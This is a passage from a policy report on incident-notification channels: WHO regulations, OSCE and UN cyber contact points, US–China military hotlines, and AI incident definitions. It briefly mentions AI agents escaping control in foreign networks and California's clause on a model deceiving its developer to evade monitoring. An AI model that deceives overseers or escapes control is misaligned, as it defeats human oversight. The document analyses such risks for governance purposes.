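WHO members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert, when a disease threatens to spread across borders and strain health systems, among other conditions. The new level may reduce the confusion of early 2020 about how seriously to take an alert. It does less to get a reluctant government to report an outbreak.

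Each state must also designate a national authority for the regulations, according to the University of Ottawa's *Global health law evolves*. A new committee of member states first met from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference describe a forum for learning and exchanging good practice. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, listed the committee's tasks, none of which mentions penalties, and argued that the draft would weaken the states' oversight of the regulations.

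The duty to notify still applies within 24 hours of assessment, as the amended text circulated by the Council of the EU shows.

Amendments to the regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. The deadline for most states was 19 July 2025, and the United States sent its rejection the day before. In a joint statement, the US health department (HHS) and the State Department objected that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority, used vague terms and threatened national sovereignty. They also accused the WHO of being open to political influence during outbreaks, especially from China. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, called the rejection misguided and noted that a few other countries had also rejected the amendments.

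On 22 January 2026 the United States left the WHO. A second joint statement from HHS and the State Department accused the organisation of obstructing the sharing of critical information during COVID-19, but did not specify what information. The panel had also found that information about cases arrived too slowly, though it credited the WHO with sending the first alert promptly.

A state can be a party to the regulations without belonging to the WHO, and the July statement said that the amendments would have bound the United States despite its withdrawal. Neither statement specifies whether Washington still considers itself bound by the original 2005 text. The second statement limits contact with the WHO to completing the withdrawal and protecting Americans' health, and says the United States will work through "direct, bilateral" partnerships. American officials who discovered a dangerous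 outbreak could therefore still notify the WHO, but the statements leave it unclear whether they would have to.

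## Cyber incidents, national terminology lists and points of contact

Governments that discuss cyber incidents have never agreed on what the subject is, whereas the health officials who disagreed about the dengue outbreak were at least answering the same four questions. Western governments use the term "cybersecurity" for the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the content that travels over networks, including foreign political messages that a government considers dangerous.

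The choice of term changes what counts as an incident. Suppose an American website accuses Russian officials of rigging an election. This is not an incident in the Western sense, because no computers were harmed, but in the Russian sense the website may threaten the country's information security, and Russia could demand an explanation. Western governments are unwilling to sign a text that might treat political speech as an attack.

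For over a decade, several organisations sponsored work on a US–Russian cyber glossary, but it stalled on the word "cybersecurity", according to the EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*. Gady and Austin found in *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy* that the two governments had also been unable to reach a common understanding on most aspects of the subject.

The same problem came up at the United Nations, where a working group of all member states discussed cyber issues from 2021 to 2025. A few members, including Argentina, Iran and Kazakhstan, suggested a shared glossary. Others objected that it would take too long and fail, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). The group settled for inviting states to share their national views on technical terms. Russia has kept its own vocabulary. In July 2026 its delegation was still pressing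 for binding agreements on "international information security", according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association.

### Two Russian–American glossaries

The EastWest Institute avoided the dispute by bringing together Russian and American experts who did not represent their governments. The experts agreed to treat "cyber" as a subset of "information". The Russians could keep their broader concept, and the Americans could define the narrower terms without accepting it.

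In April 2011 the group published 20 definitions in English and Russian, ranging from cyberspace to cyber exploitation. Jackson (2011), in *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts*, quotes two of them. Cyberspace is "an electronic medium" in which people create, send, store and delete information. Cybersecurity is the ability of cyberspace to resist intentional and unintentional threats.

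The experts made progress partly by leaving out the hardest terms. Valery Yaschenko of Moscow State University, who helped lead the work, told an EastWest Institute meeting that the first stage had covered only terms containing the word "cyber", such as cyber infrastructure and cyber attack. This excluded "information security", the term at the centre of the dispute. The second edition, *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* (Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues, 2014), added 20 terms. Yaschenko said the aim was to avoid scientific arguments and offer useful "political" definitions, according to the EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2*.

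The glossaries did not bind either government, and there is little sign that officials used them. When the American and Russian presidents agreed on cyber arrangements in 2013, they called the subject "information and communications technologies", and so avoided choosing between the two vocabularies. Years later, Russian and American authors writing for Russia Matters still thought cyber terms needed to be clarified as far as possible. But the glossaries showed that experts from rival countries could agree on definitions, which sceptics on both sides had called impossible.

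### The OSCE's lists and contact points

Russia and the United States both belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), so the organization could not avoid the dispute by choosing its members. It adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. The OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) contains the full text. Under the ninth measure, each state provides a list of its own terms with definitions, "in the absence of agreed terminology". The states hoped to produce a consensus glossary eventually.

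Serbia took charge of the measure on national terminology lists. In 2020, a team of university students went through 225 documents that states had submitted and found more than 1,800 terms. The collection now has over 2,000, but the organisers have given up on a consensus glossary, according to *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025). Pleil explains that the terms often reflect governments' political and ideological differences.

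Such lists help officials interpret messages. An official who receives a Russian note about an "information attack" can look up what the phrase means in Russian law. The lists do less to ensure that a government sends a note, since each government still uses its own definition to decide whether an event calls for one. The OSCE measures also leave the threshold to each state, because they encourage states to adopt their own scales of seriousness. Pleil describes in detail how Serbia compiled the glossary but records no case of a government relying on it during an incident.

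The contact points have been more useful. States name officials whom others can reach about a cyber incident, and report any change within 30 days. About 60% of OSCE states had named contacts in 2015, and all but one have now. Since 2017, states have also been able to send messages about cyber issues over the OSCE's existing secure network between capitals. They have nine standard forms for these messages, including ones for reporting an incident, requesting information and expressing a concern. The forms can prevent some misunderstandings even if states have not agreed on terminology, because a request for information sent on its own form is hard to mistake for an accusation.

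The OSCE doesn't track how often states use the points of contact, but some have described their experience. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident. The Czech Republic warned others of malicious activity against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including an attack on a company that runs computer systems for local councils. In all three cases, the government was seeking help or warning others rather than reporting something it had caused.

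### Washington and Moscow in 2013 and 2016

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links for cyber incidents, which the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from each other's territory.
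- Officials could send formal inquiries about incidents "of national concern" through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.
- The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a direct voice line for use in a crisis.

The second link was for asking questions. Unlike the 1971 accident agreement, the 2013 arrangement did not require notification or list events that would trigger it. Inquiries suit cyber incidents because the victim often notices first, and the government of the country where an attack seems to originate may know nothing about it. But an inquiry achieves little unless the other government is willing to answer honestly.

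The United States first used the new channel on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. By then Russian military intelligence had published documents stolen from the Democratic Party, and someone had been probing American election systems. In its message, the United States wrote, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace", and said it would hold Russia to those standards, according to an NBC News report carried by NBC Philadelphia.

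The US Senate Intelligence Committee later found that each side had sent four messages and that only three of the eight were substantive. The Americans followed their first message with further technical details. Moscow replied that it had no connection with the activity and had suffered some of the same attacks.

Even the significance of using the channel was unclear. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that she did not regard it as an escalation. Russian officials had often objected that Washington was not using the standard official channels, and this was a way to meet that objection. The Kremlin's spokesman called it an ordinary line for conversations between leaders, a description that VOA's *Kremlin* rated false. Tobias Nanz, a German researcher on the hotline, told VOA that in diplomacy the choice of medium can matter more than the message. That ambiguity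 is another reason to send routine messages over such a channel.

It is hard to say whether the message had any effect, because it was one of several warnings. The CIA director had raised the matter with the head of Russia's security service in August, and Obama had confronted Putin at a summit in September. The committee concluded that high-level warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russia's activity. Russia continued to spread stolen emails, run covert social media campaigns and break into state voting infrastructure through election day. In the last days before the vote, its military intelligence officers sent more than 100 deceptive emails to election officials and organisations in Florida.

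Some of Obama's advisers thought the warnings had prevented something worse. Avril Haines, then deputy national security adviser, judged that Obama's warning to Putin had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself. That is possible, but nobody outside Russia can easily check what its government would otherwise have done. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Policy Response to the Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Elections* (2019) records the committee's vice chairman, Senator Mark Warner, saying it was "perhaps impossible to know".

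The episode also exposed a weakness in the narrow Western concept. The committee found that American officials at first thought the theft of the Democrats' emails was ordinary espionage. Hardly any had considered that Russia might use the stolen material to influence voters, and they handled the cyber and geopolitical sides of the campaign separately until August. The committee did not blame terminology for this, but officials who thought of "information security" in the Russian sense might have seen the connection sooner.

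### The United Nations directory

UN members had the more modest aim of making sure that each government knows whom to call. A UN expert group proposed a global directory of contacts in 2015, and members agreed to create it in 2022. It opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024).

The directory is a password-protected website that lists technical and diplomatic contacts. It doesn't carry sensitive messages. An official phones or emails a counterpart, describes the incident, asks for information and suggests a channel for further discussion. The counterpart replies at once if possible, or says when an answer will come. Participation is voluntary, and no state has promised to notify others of any particular event.

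| | OSCE contact points | UN directory |
|---|---|---|
| States taking part | All but one | Over 120 of 193 by October 2025 |
| Test messages | Twice a year, since 2016 | Twice a year, since 2024 |
| Time to confirm receipt | 24 hours | 24 hours (Dominioni) or 48 hours (Pleil) |
| Response | Good overall | 60–70% in 2024 |
| Standard forms | Nine | Still under discussion in late 2025 |

Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) gives the latest UN membership figure. If 62% of UN members take part and 65% of those answer, a government contacting another member at random would have about a 40% chance of a reply (0.62 × 0.65). The chance may now be higher, since the response rates date from the directory's first year. But the test only requires members to confirm receipt within a day or two, which is much easier than explaining an incident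 during a crisis.

A government may fail to reply even when it is willing to talk. Before the directory opened, UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, studied older directories and warned that contact details go out of date. It recommended asking for updates regularly and noted that only a few of the organisations running directories sent test messages. Poorer states also need trained staff. The UN, UNIDIR and the UN's telecommunications agency held the first practice exercise in March 2025, with scenarios set in different time zones.

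Dominioni observes that proposals for tests and exercises won more support once states presented them as ways to make the directory work. Some states resisted more ambitious additions, such as real-time information sharing and a way to settle disputes, and some objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on other states' conduct. This caution probably helped rivals to join, but it also means the directory is no help when a government gives an evasive answer.

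In July 2025 UN members agreed to continue the directory under a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, with regular tests and exercises. All 193 members were due to launch the Mechanism in March 2026, according to interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*. At the Mechanism's July 2026 plenary, Argentina's delegate said the directory's success would depend on states having the confidence to use it, as well as on test messages. Vanuatu's delegate complained that the same few officials had to operate several overlapping channels, and asked for guidance on when to use each. Both remarks are in a transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Delegates expected smaller thematic groups to take up the practical work in December.

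### Attribution, secrecy and deliberate attacks

Scientists traced the radioactive clouds of 1986 and 2017 using physical evidence, but digital evidence is easier to fake. Pleil describes how attackers route their operations through other people's computers, copy another group's code or plant phrases in a foreign language. Governments may also hire outsiders so they can deny involvement. In March 2016 the American delegation to the OSCE called cyberattacks "virtually untraceable".

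That was an exaggeration. On 7 October the US government said publicly that it was confident Russia had directed the theft of the emails. It declined in the same statement to blame the Russian government for the scanning of election systems, although most of it came from servers that a Russian company operated. Attribution is often possible but slow, and officials may know who was responsible for one part of an incident long before they know about the rest.

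Knowing who broke into a network also doesn't establish why they did it. An intruder may be gathering secrets or preparing to shut the network down, and the early signs can look the same. Pleil warns that leaders could misjudge the intruder's purpose and escalate. This danger is plausible, but there is little historical evidence for it, since Pleil also notes that none of the known operations using false identities has led to an escalation.

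A government can allow for this uncertainty in its early messages by reporting what is happening on its networks and asking for information without naming a culprit. At the July 2026 plenary, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate urged states to establish the facts and avoid premature accusations. Tonga's delegate described how existing relationships had brought rapid help after an attack on the country's health system in 2025. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later made a joint public attribution.

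A useful warning about a vulnerability, a flaw that lets attackers in, explains the flaw so that others can repair it, but anyone who obtains the warning can use it to attack systems that still have the flaw. An intelligence agency may also want to keep a flaw secret for use in its own operations. The last OSCE measure encourages states to report vulnerabilities responsibly and to share remedies through protected channels. At the UN, China, the Netherlands and Singapore were among the states that wanted to add vulnerability disclosure to the agreed list of confidence-building measures, but the proposal did not win enough support. An AI notice that explained how a model had got past its safeguards would carry a similar risk. A state could send a bare warning first, as under the nuclear convention, and share the details once developers had fixed the weakness.

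Some governments cause the incidents they would have to report. No reporting form or contact list would have led Russia to announce its own operation against a US election. Only a promise to refrain from certain operations, such as the 2015 US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft, addresses such deliberate attacks.

A government might still want to warn others if one of its operations went wrong. Self-spreading malware can travel far beyond its intended targets, and the government that released it would know best how to stop it, but a warning would amount to admitting that it released the malware. An intelligence service that lost control of an AI agent would face the same choice. An agreement could make a warning easier to send by letting a government describe a dangerous program, and how to block it, without saying who made it.

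## United States–China military channels and why calls went unanswered

Even a well-drafted warning is useless if nobody answers the call. The United States and China have set up crisis links since 1998, but Beijing has rarely used them in a crisis, as Freeman and McFarland show in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). The two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea have a better record, although China has broken those off too.

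### The existing channels

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a hotline between the two leaders in 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministers signed in January 1998, provides for meetings but not for calls in a crisis. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, sets out an annual session of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. It also provides for working groups in which experts study particular questions, and for special meetings if both sides agree. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking".

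The Defense Telephone Link connects senior defence officials. The United States formally proposed it in 2004, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, agreed to it four years later. An American commander first used it in May 2008, to discuss flights carrying earthquake relief to Sichuan.

The link requires 48 hours' notice for ordinary calls, which is why Elmgren and Koh think it is too slow for AI incidents. In a crisis, however, either side may request a call without advance notice under an annex published by the USC US-China Institute. The request names the caller, the person wanted, the reason and a proposed time. The other side should accept or refuse in writing within 24 hours, and it may offer a different official if the first is unavailable. The annex is voluntary, and even if both sides followed it perfectly, waiting a day for an answer would be too long for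 ministers whose power grid was failing.

In November 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, described them as the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had concluded. China had long opposed an agreement on encounters because it would imply a hostile relationship like the Soviet–American one, according to a news summary from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The head of the US Navy had raised much the same objection in 2011.

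The second memorandum is not binding and draws mainly on rules that both countries already recognised, such as the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Under a 2015 annex on aircraft, crews should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (The Diplomat, *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences*, 2015). A pilot with orders to drive another aircraft away could easily claim that exception.

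### Four crises

| Crisis | Who called | Response | Contacts cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy bombing, 1999 | President Clinton | Jiang refused the call for several days | China suspended military contacts |
| Hainan air collision, 2001 | The US ambassador, then officials in Washington | A first meeting about 12 hours later | The United States restricted military contacts |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | The US defence secretary and top general | Neither got through | China cancelled military talks and suspended others |
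| Balloon shot down, 2023 | The US defence secretary | China's defence minister declined | The United States called off a visit by its secretary of state |

During the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it an accident, apologised and later paid for a new building. Clinton's unanswered call to Jiang was to apologise, according to Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*. There is no sign of a technical fault on the line. Jiang knew who had bombed the embassy, and a call could only have given him an explanation that many Chinese people did not believe. The US military's news service, DVIDS, reported that the two militaries agreed in January 2000 on a plan to resume contacts, including the maritime talks.

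On Sunday 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The fighter pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan island, where the Chinese military held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, but Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, say that nobody used it. American diplomats' recollections fit the second version better, because they describe ordinary calls from the embassy to the foreign ministry. "They weren't accepting any phone calls from us," Ambassador Joseph Prueher remembers in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026).

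The first hours of silence may have had mundane causes. Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry apparently had no 24-hour operations centre. American officials later heard that most senior Chinese leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day.

The later delays came from how China made decisions. Jiang did not delegate the matter, so talks almost stopped when he left for Latin America. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, got Argentine officials to carry a phone to her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue. The foreign ministry promised access to the crew on the second day, but the PLA did not allow it until late on the third. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the defence ministry. An AI channel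 run by diplomats could have the same problem if the incident involved a military system.

An earlier message had also failed. The EP-3's pilot had used an emergency frequency to request permission to land but got no reply. China then accused the crew of landing without permission. American officials later accepted that the base might not have received or understood the request, and they said they were sorry about this in the letter that ended the crisis.

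This time Washington cut back military contacts. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld stopped visits by ships and aircraft and reviewed other exchanges case by case. The White House had objected to a Defense Department memo outlining a complete suspension. The senior defence talks resumed in late 2002.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China suspended a series of military, law enforcement and climate talks, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat. Its foreign ministry listed the maritime consultations among the cancelled military talks. The telephone link formally stayed in place, but the two militaries did not restore regular contact until December 2023,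 according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. A call could have helped prevent an accident during the visit, but it would not have settled the dispute, because Beijing understood what Pelosi was doing and objected to it.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. Knickmeyer (2023) reported in *'It just rang'* that Austin requested a call within hours. China declined, and its defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. People often describe the call as unanswered, but it was refused, which the annex on crisis calls allows.

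### A call that worked

In autumn 2020, American officials learned that the PLA seriously feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. Milley used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure his counterpart, and allegedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial talks, through which the Pentagon had heard about Beijing's fears.

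They also contrast this call with the one about the balloon. In 2020 China thought an attack might be imminent and wanted to know what the Americans intended. In 2023 the Americans wanted to talk after shooting the balloon down, and China wanted to show its displeasure. The 2020 success suggests, though a single case can't establish, that Chinese officials are more likely to take a call that offers information they urgently need. A warning that an American AI agent was running out of control in Chinese networks would offer such information. An American demand for an explanation of a Chinese agent might get a slower response.

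### How American officials explain the silence

Ely Ratner, then a senior US defence official, told senators after the balloon incident that the difficulty of reaching the PLA was "really dangerous". He accused China of opening and closing channels to signal whether it was pleased with Washington. David Sedney, who had negotiated the telephone link for the Pentagon, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. But when the subject was sensitive, he said, they would say they had to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

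Routine traffic helped on the Soviet–American link, but Sedney's experience shows that it isn't enough when the people who answer have no authority to reply. Morris and Marcrum explain that senior PLA officers can't speak to a foreign military in a crisis until civilian Communist Party leaders approve what they will say. A junior official who spoke without approval could be accused of being under foreign influence, according to Freeman and McFarland.

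Morris and Marcrum argue that Beijing delays on purpose to gain leverage. They cite the PLA's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, which advises officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release" and recommends military pressure during a crisis. But the book also says in the same passage that some transparency is necessary, and most governments try to control what they tell a rival. Prueher offers a less sinister explanation, that Chinese officials want a plan before they start talking. Both explanations could be true, and an American waiting for a reply would have trouble telling whether Beijing was stalling or still deciding.

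Ruhl has proposed a text-only link, which Freeman and McFarland think would suit the Chinese system. A junior official could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to its content, and leaders would have time to read it before deciding how to answer. The sender of an AI warning might need only that confirmation in the first hour.

### The Chinese objection

American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. Chinese officials and scholars argue that crisis channels and rules for safe encounters make these operations less risky, and therefore easier for the United States to continue. Freeman and McFarland sum up this view as "seatbelts for speeders," because a driver who feels protected may drive faster.

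Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister in 2001, wrote in his memoirs that the Hainan collision "seemed accidental" but had "a certain inevitability", because American flights had become more frequent and come closer to Chinese waters. At the maritime talks in October 2010, PLA delegates similarly blamed continued American operations for any risk, which implied that another collision would be entirely the Americans' fault.

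The objection also concerns trust. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said the PLA requires trust before transparency, whereas Western militaries treat transparency as the basis for trust. Hu Bo of Peking University says the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, but China is weaker than the United States and can't be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

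The argument about seatbelts is hard to test. Tang writes that American reconnaissance flights go back to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, so the channels did not cause them. But he also writes that the flights increased in the second half of 2000, after the first hotline and the maritime agreement. China's position also became less consistent once its navy began operating near American territory. In 2014, China sent an intelligence ship to waters off Hawaii while other Chinese ships were taking part in an American-led exercise there.

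The objection is stronger against the claim that better communication would solve most of the problem. Some American sceptics agree that competing interests cause more of the trouble between the two militaries than misunderstanding does. Neither country has an obvious interest in a runaway AI agent, so an AI channel should be easier to defend in Beijing than one that makes surveillance safer. But Chinese officials could suspect that a promise to give notice would let American companies take more risks and explain themselves afterwards. If they insist on political trust first, the channel may have to wait for progress on Taiwan or chip controls.

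### The talks that lasted

The maritime consultations have continued through most of these quarrels, with interruptions. After the 2001 collision the two sides had trouble arranging meetings, and they did not hold their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search and rescue drill, until 2006. They held no maritime talks in 2007 and no full annual session in 2011. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) described the talks held in Hawaii that November as long-standing. The cancellation after Pelosi's visit interrupted the meetings again, but they later resumed.

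The two militaries held a working group meeting in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to CGTN (2026). They met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for a second working group meeting and the annual session, where they reviewed how each side had followed the 2014 rules on encounters. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) adds that they discussed topics for 2027. The Shanghai meeting began two days after the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips. In the Global Times article *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese military expert said regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation and friction, so such talks have support on the Chinese side too.

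Because of this record, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy uses the consultations as the model for its proposed AI dialogue. Godek and Elmgren conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see practical or strategic value in taking part. In 2008 the PLA wanted to widen the maritime meetings to include policy differences, and the Americans resisted. An AI dialogue would face similar pressure to take up chip controls.

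It is less clear whether the maritime talks have made encounters safer. Chinese ships harassed American surveillance vessels in 2009, and Chinese fighters flew unusually close to American aircraft in 2010. The US commander in the Pacific said in July 2013 that the two forces were behaving more professionally around each other, but a Chinese fighter dangerously confronted an American patrol plane in August 2014. The talks also do little in the first hours of a crisis. When Chinese ships surrounded an American vessel in March 2009, Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled that an American call "just rang". Officials from the two sides did not speak until about 24 hours later. The talks are a good precedent for agreeing on definitions and reviewing past incidents, but not for urgent notification.

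### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Each side can check whether the other attended a meeting much more easily than whether it kept a promise to limit its hacking. During Xi's 2015 state visit, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage.

There is some evidence that China complied at first. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by China-based groups. But it said the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and fewer detected break-ins could also mean that hackers had become better at hiding. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against technology companies, and the Justice Department said this broke the 2015 commitment. China denied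 the accusation. Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable".

The dispute was difficult to settle because the pledge's wording did not prohibit ordinary espionage, so a violation depended on why someone had stolen the information. A stolen aircraft design could help an air force understand a rival's weapons or help a manufacturer copy them. Kimmel observes that neither government trusts the other to judge intent. An AI agreement that required notice only of "unintentional" incidents would have the same problem, but one that required notice whenever an agent entered foreign networks would not depend on anyone's motive.

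## How AI incidents are defined and whether the criteria catch them

Existing definitions of an AI incident depend on whether an AI system has caused harm, which outsiders can often check. They mostly avoid the question of motive, which made the 2015 hacking pledge so hard to enforce. But some of the most worrying incidents hurt nobody, and a government may need a warning before there is any harm to check.

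### Definitions based on harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed a definition for general use. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves graver harm of the same kinds. Events that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses, are classed as hazards rather than incidents.

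*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this with broader definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, so it includes near misses and unproven claims. That suits a database, whose editors can correct a doubtful entry later. Lawmakers have been more cautious because their definitions determine when a company breaks the law by failing to report an incident.

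| Text | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, incident | An AI system leads to harm | Any harm of the listed kinds | None |
| OECD, serious incident | The same | Death or other serious harm | None |
| OECD, hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | None | None |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
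| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | As in the Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of model weights or tampering with them; loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer | Death or bodily injury for theft, tampering and loss of control; over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for catastrophic harm; a materially higher risk of catastrophe for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
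| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Harm to a network or its data | "Relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

The EU's fixed deadlines for reporting incidents do not cover general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. For these models, the AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. The code also defines near misses, but a company has to report one only if it judges that the event materially undermines its safety case for the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a near miss would reach the EU's AI Office faster as an update to the company's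 safety documents than as an incident report.

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its deception clause is the only one of the four that requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of such models to report, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

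The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition with a much shorter deadline. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but in New York it can start as soon as the developer knows enough to have "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its final conclusion. New York's wording would suit the US–China channel, since nobody has said when the period for a "prompt" warning would begin.

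### Where American and Chinese ideas of risk meet

China's closest equivalent to these laws is a set of rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which its internet regulator brought into force in November 2025. The deadlines are far shorter than the American ones, but the operator of the affected network has to report, rather than the developer of the AI model as in California. A national emergency plan that China issued in 2025 also mentions AI security.

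The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. This is almost the OECD definition. Researchers from two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The report does not represent any country's position, but the similarity suggests that a general definition would not be the hard part of a US–China agreement.

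The two countries' experts also fear some of the same disasters. California law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The World Internet Conference's most severe risk category covers loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The Conference lists misuse and threats to critical systems separately, among the risks that have already caused considerable harm.

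The Chinese-led report and California's incident definition differ most over information and society. The report treats "information integrity" as one of the three most pressing areas of risk and has another category for gradual effects on areas such as employment and education. California's definition has no equivalent of either. The US federal government may not share California's view, but the gap resembles the old dispute between "cybersecurity" and "information security". If China asked for notices about AI-generated political content, American officials would have the same reasons to refuse as they had in the cyber talks.

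The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories are useful for research but would make poor triggers for notification, because officials in the power-grid case would not know at first which one applied.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms as part of their unofficial talks. Like the Russian–American cyber glossaries, it could help officials interpret messages, but it binds neither government.

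Negotiators would find little in either side's texts to copy for military AI accidents. The World Internet Conference's report leaves out military uses, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the US federal government.

### Reporting duties in twenty other jurisdictions

Other countries also offer few models. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but host no developer of frontier models. The sample includes the European Union, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. Of their 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 were provisions that imposed or recommended a duty, and 78 were confirmed absences of any such provision.

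Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law supplies one for two of these, France and Germany. The share of jurisdictions is half rather than three-quarters because one jurisdiction can account for several records.

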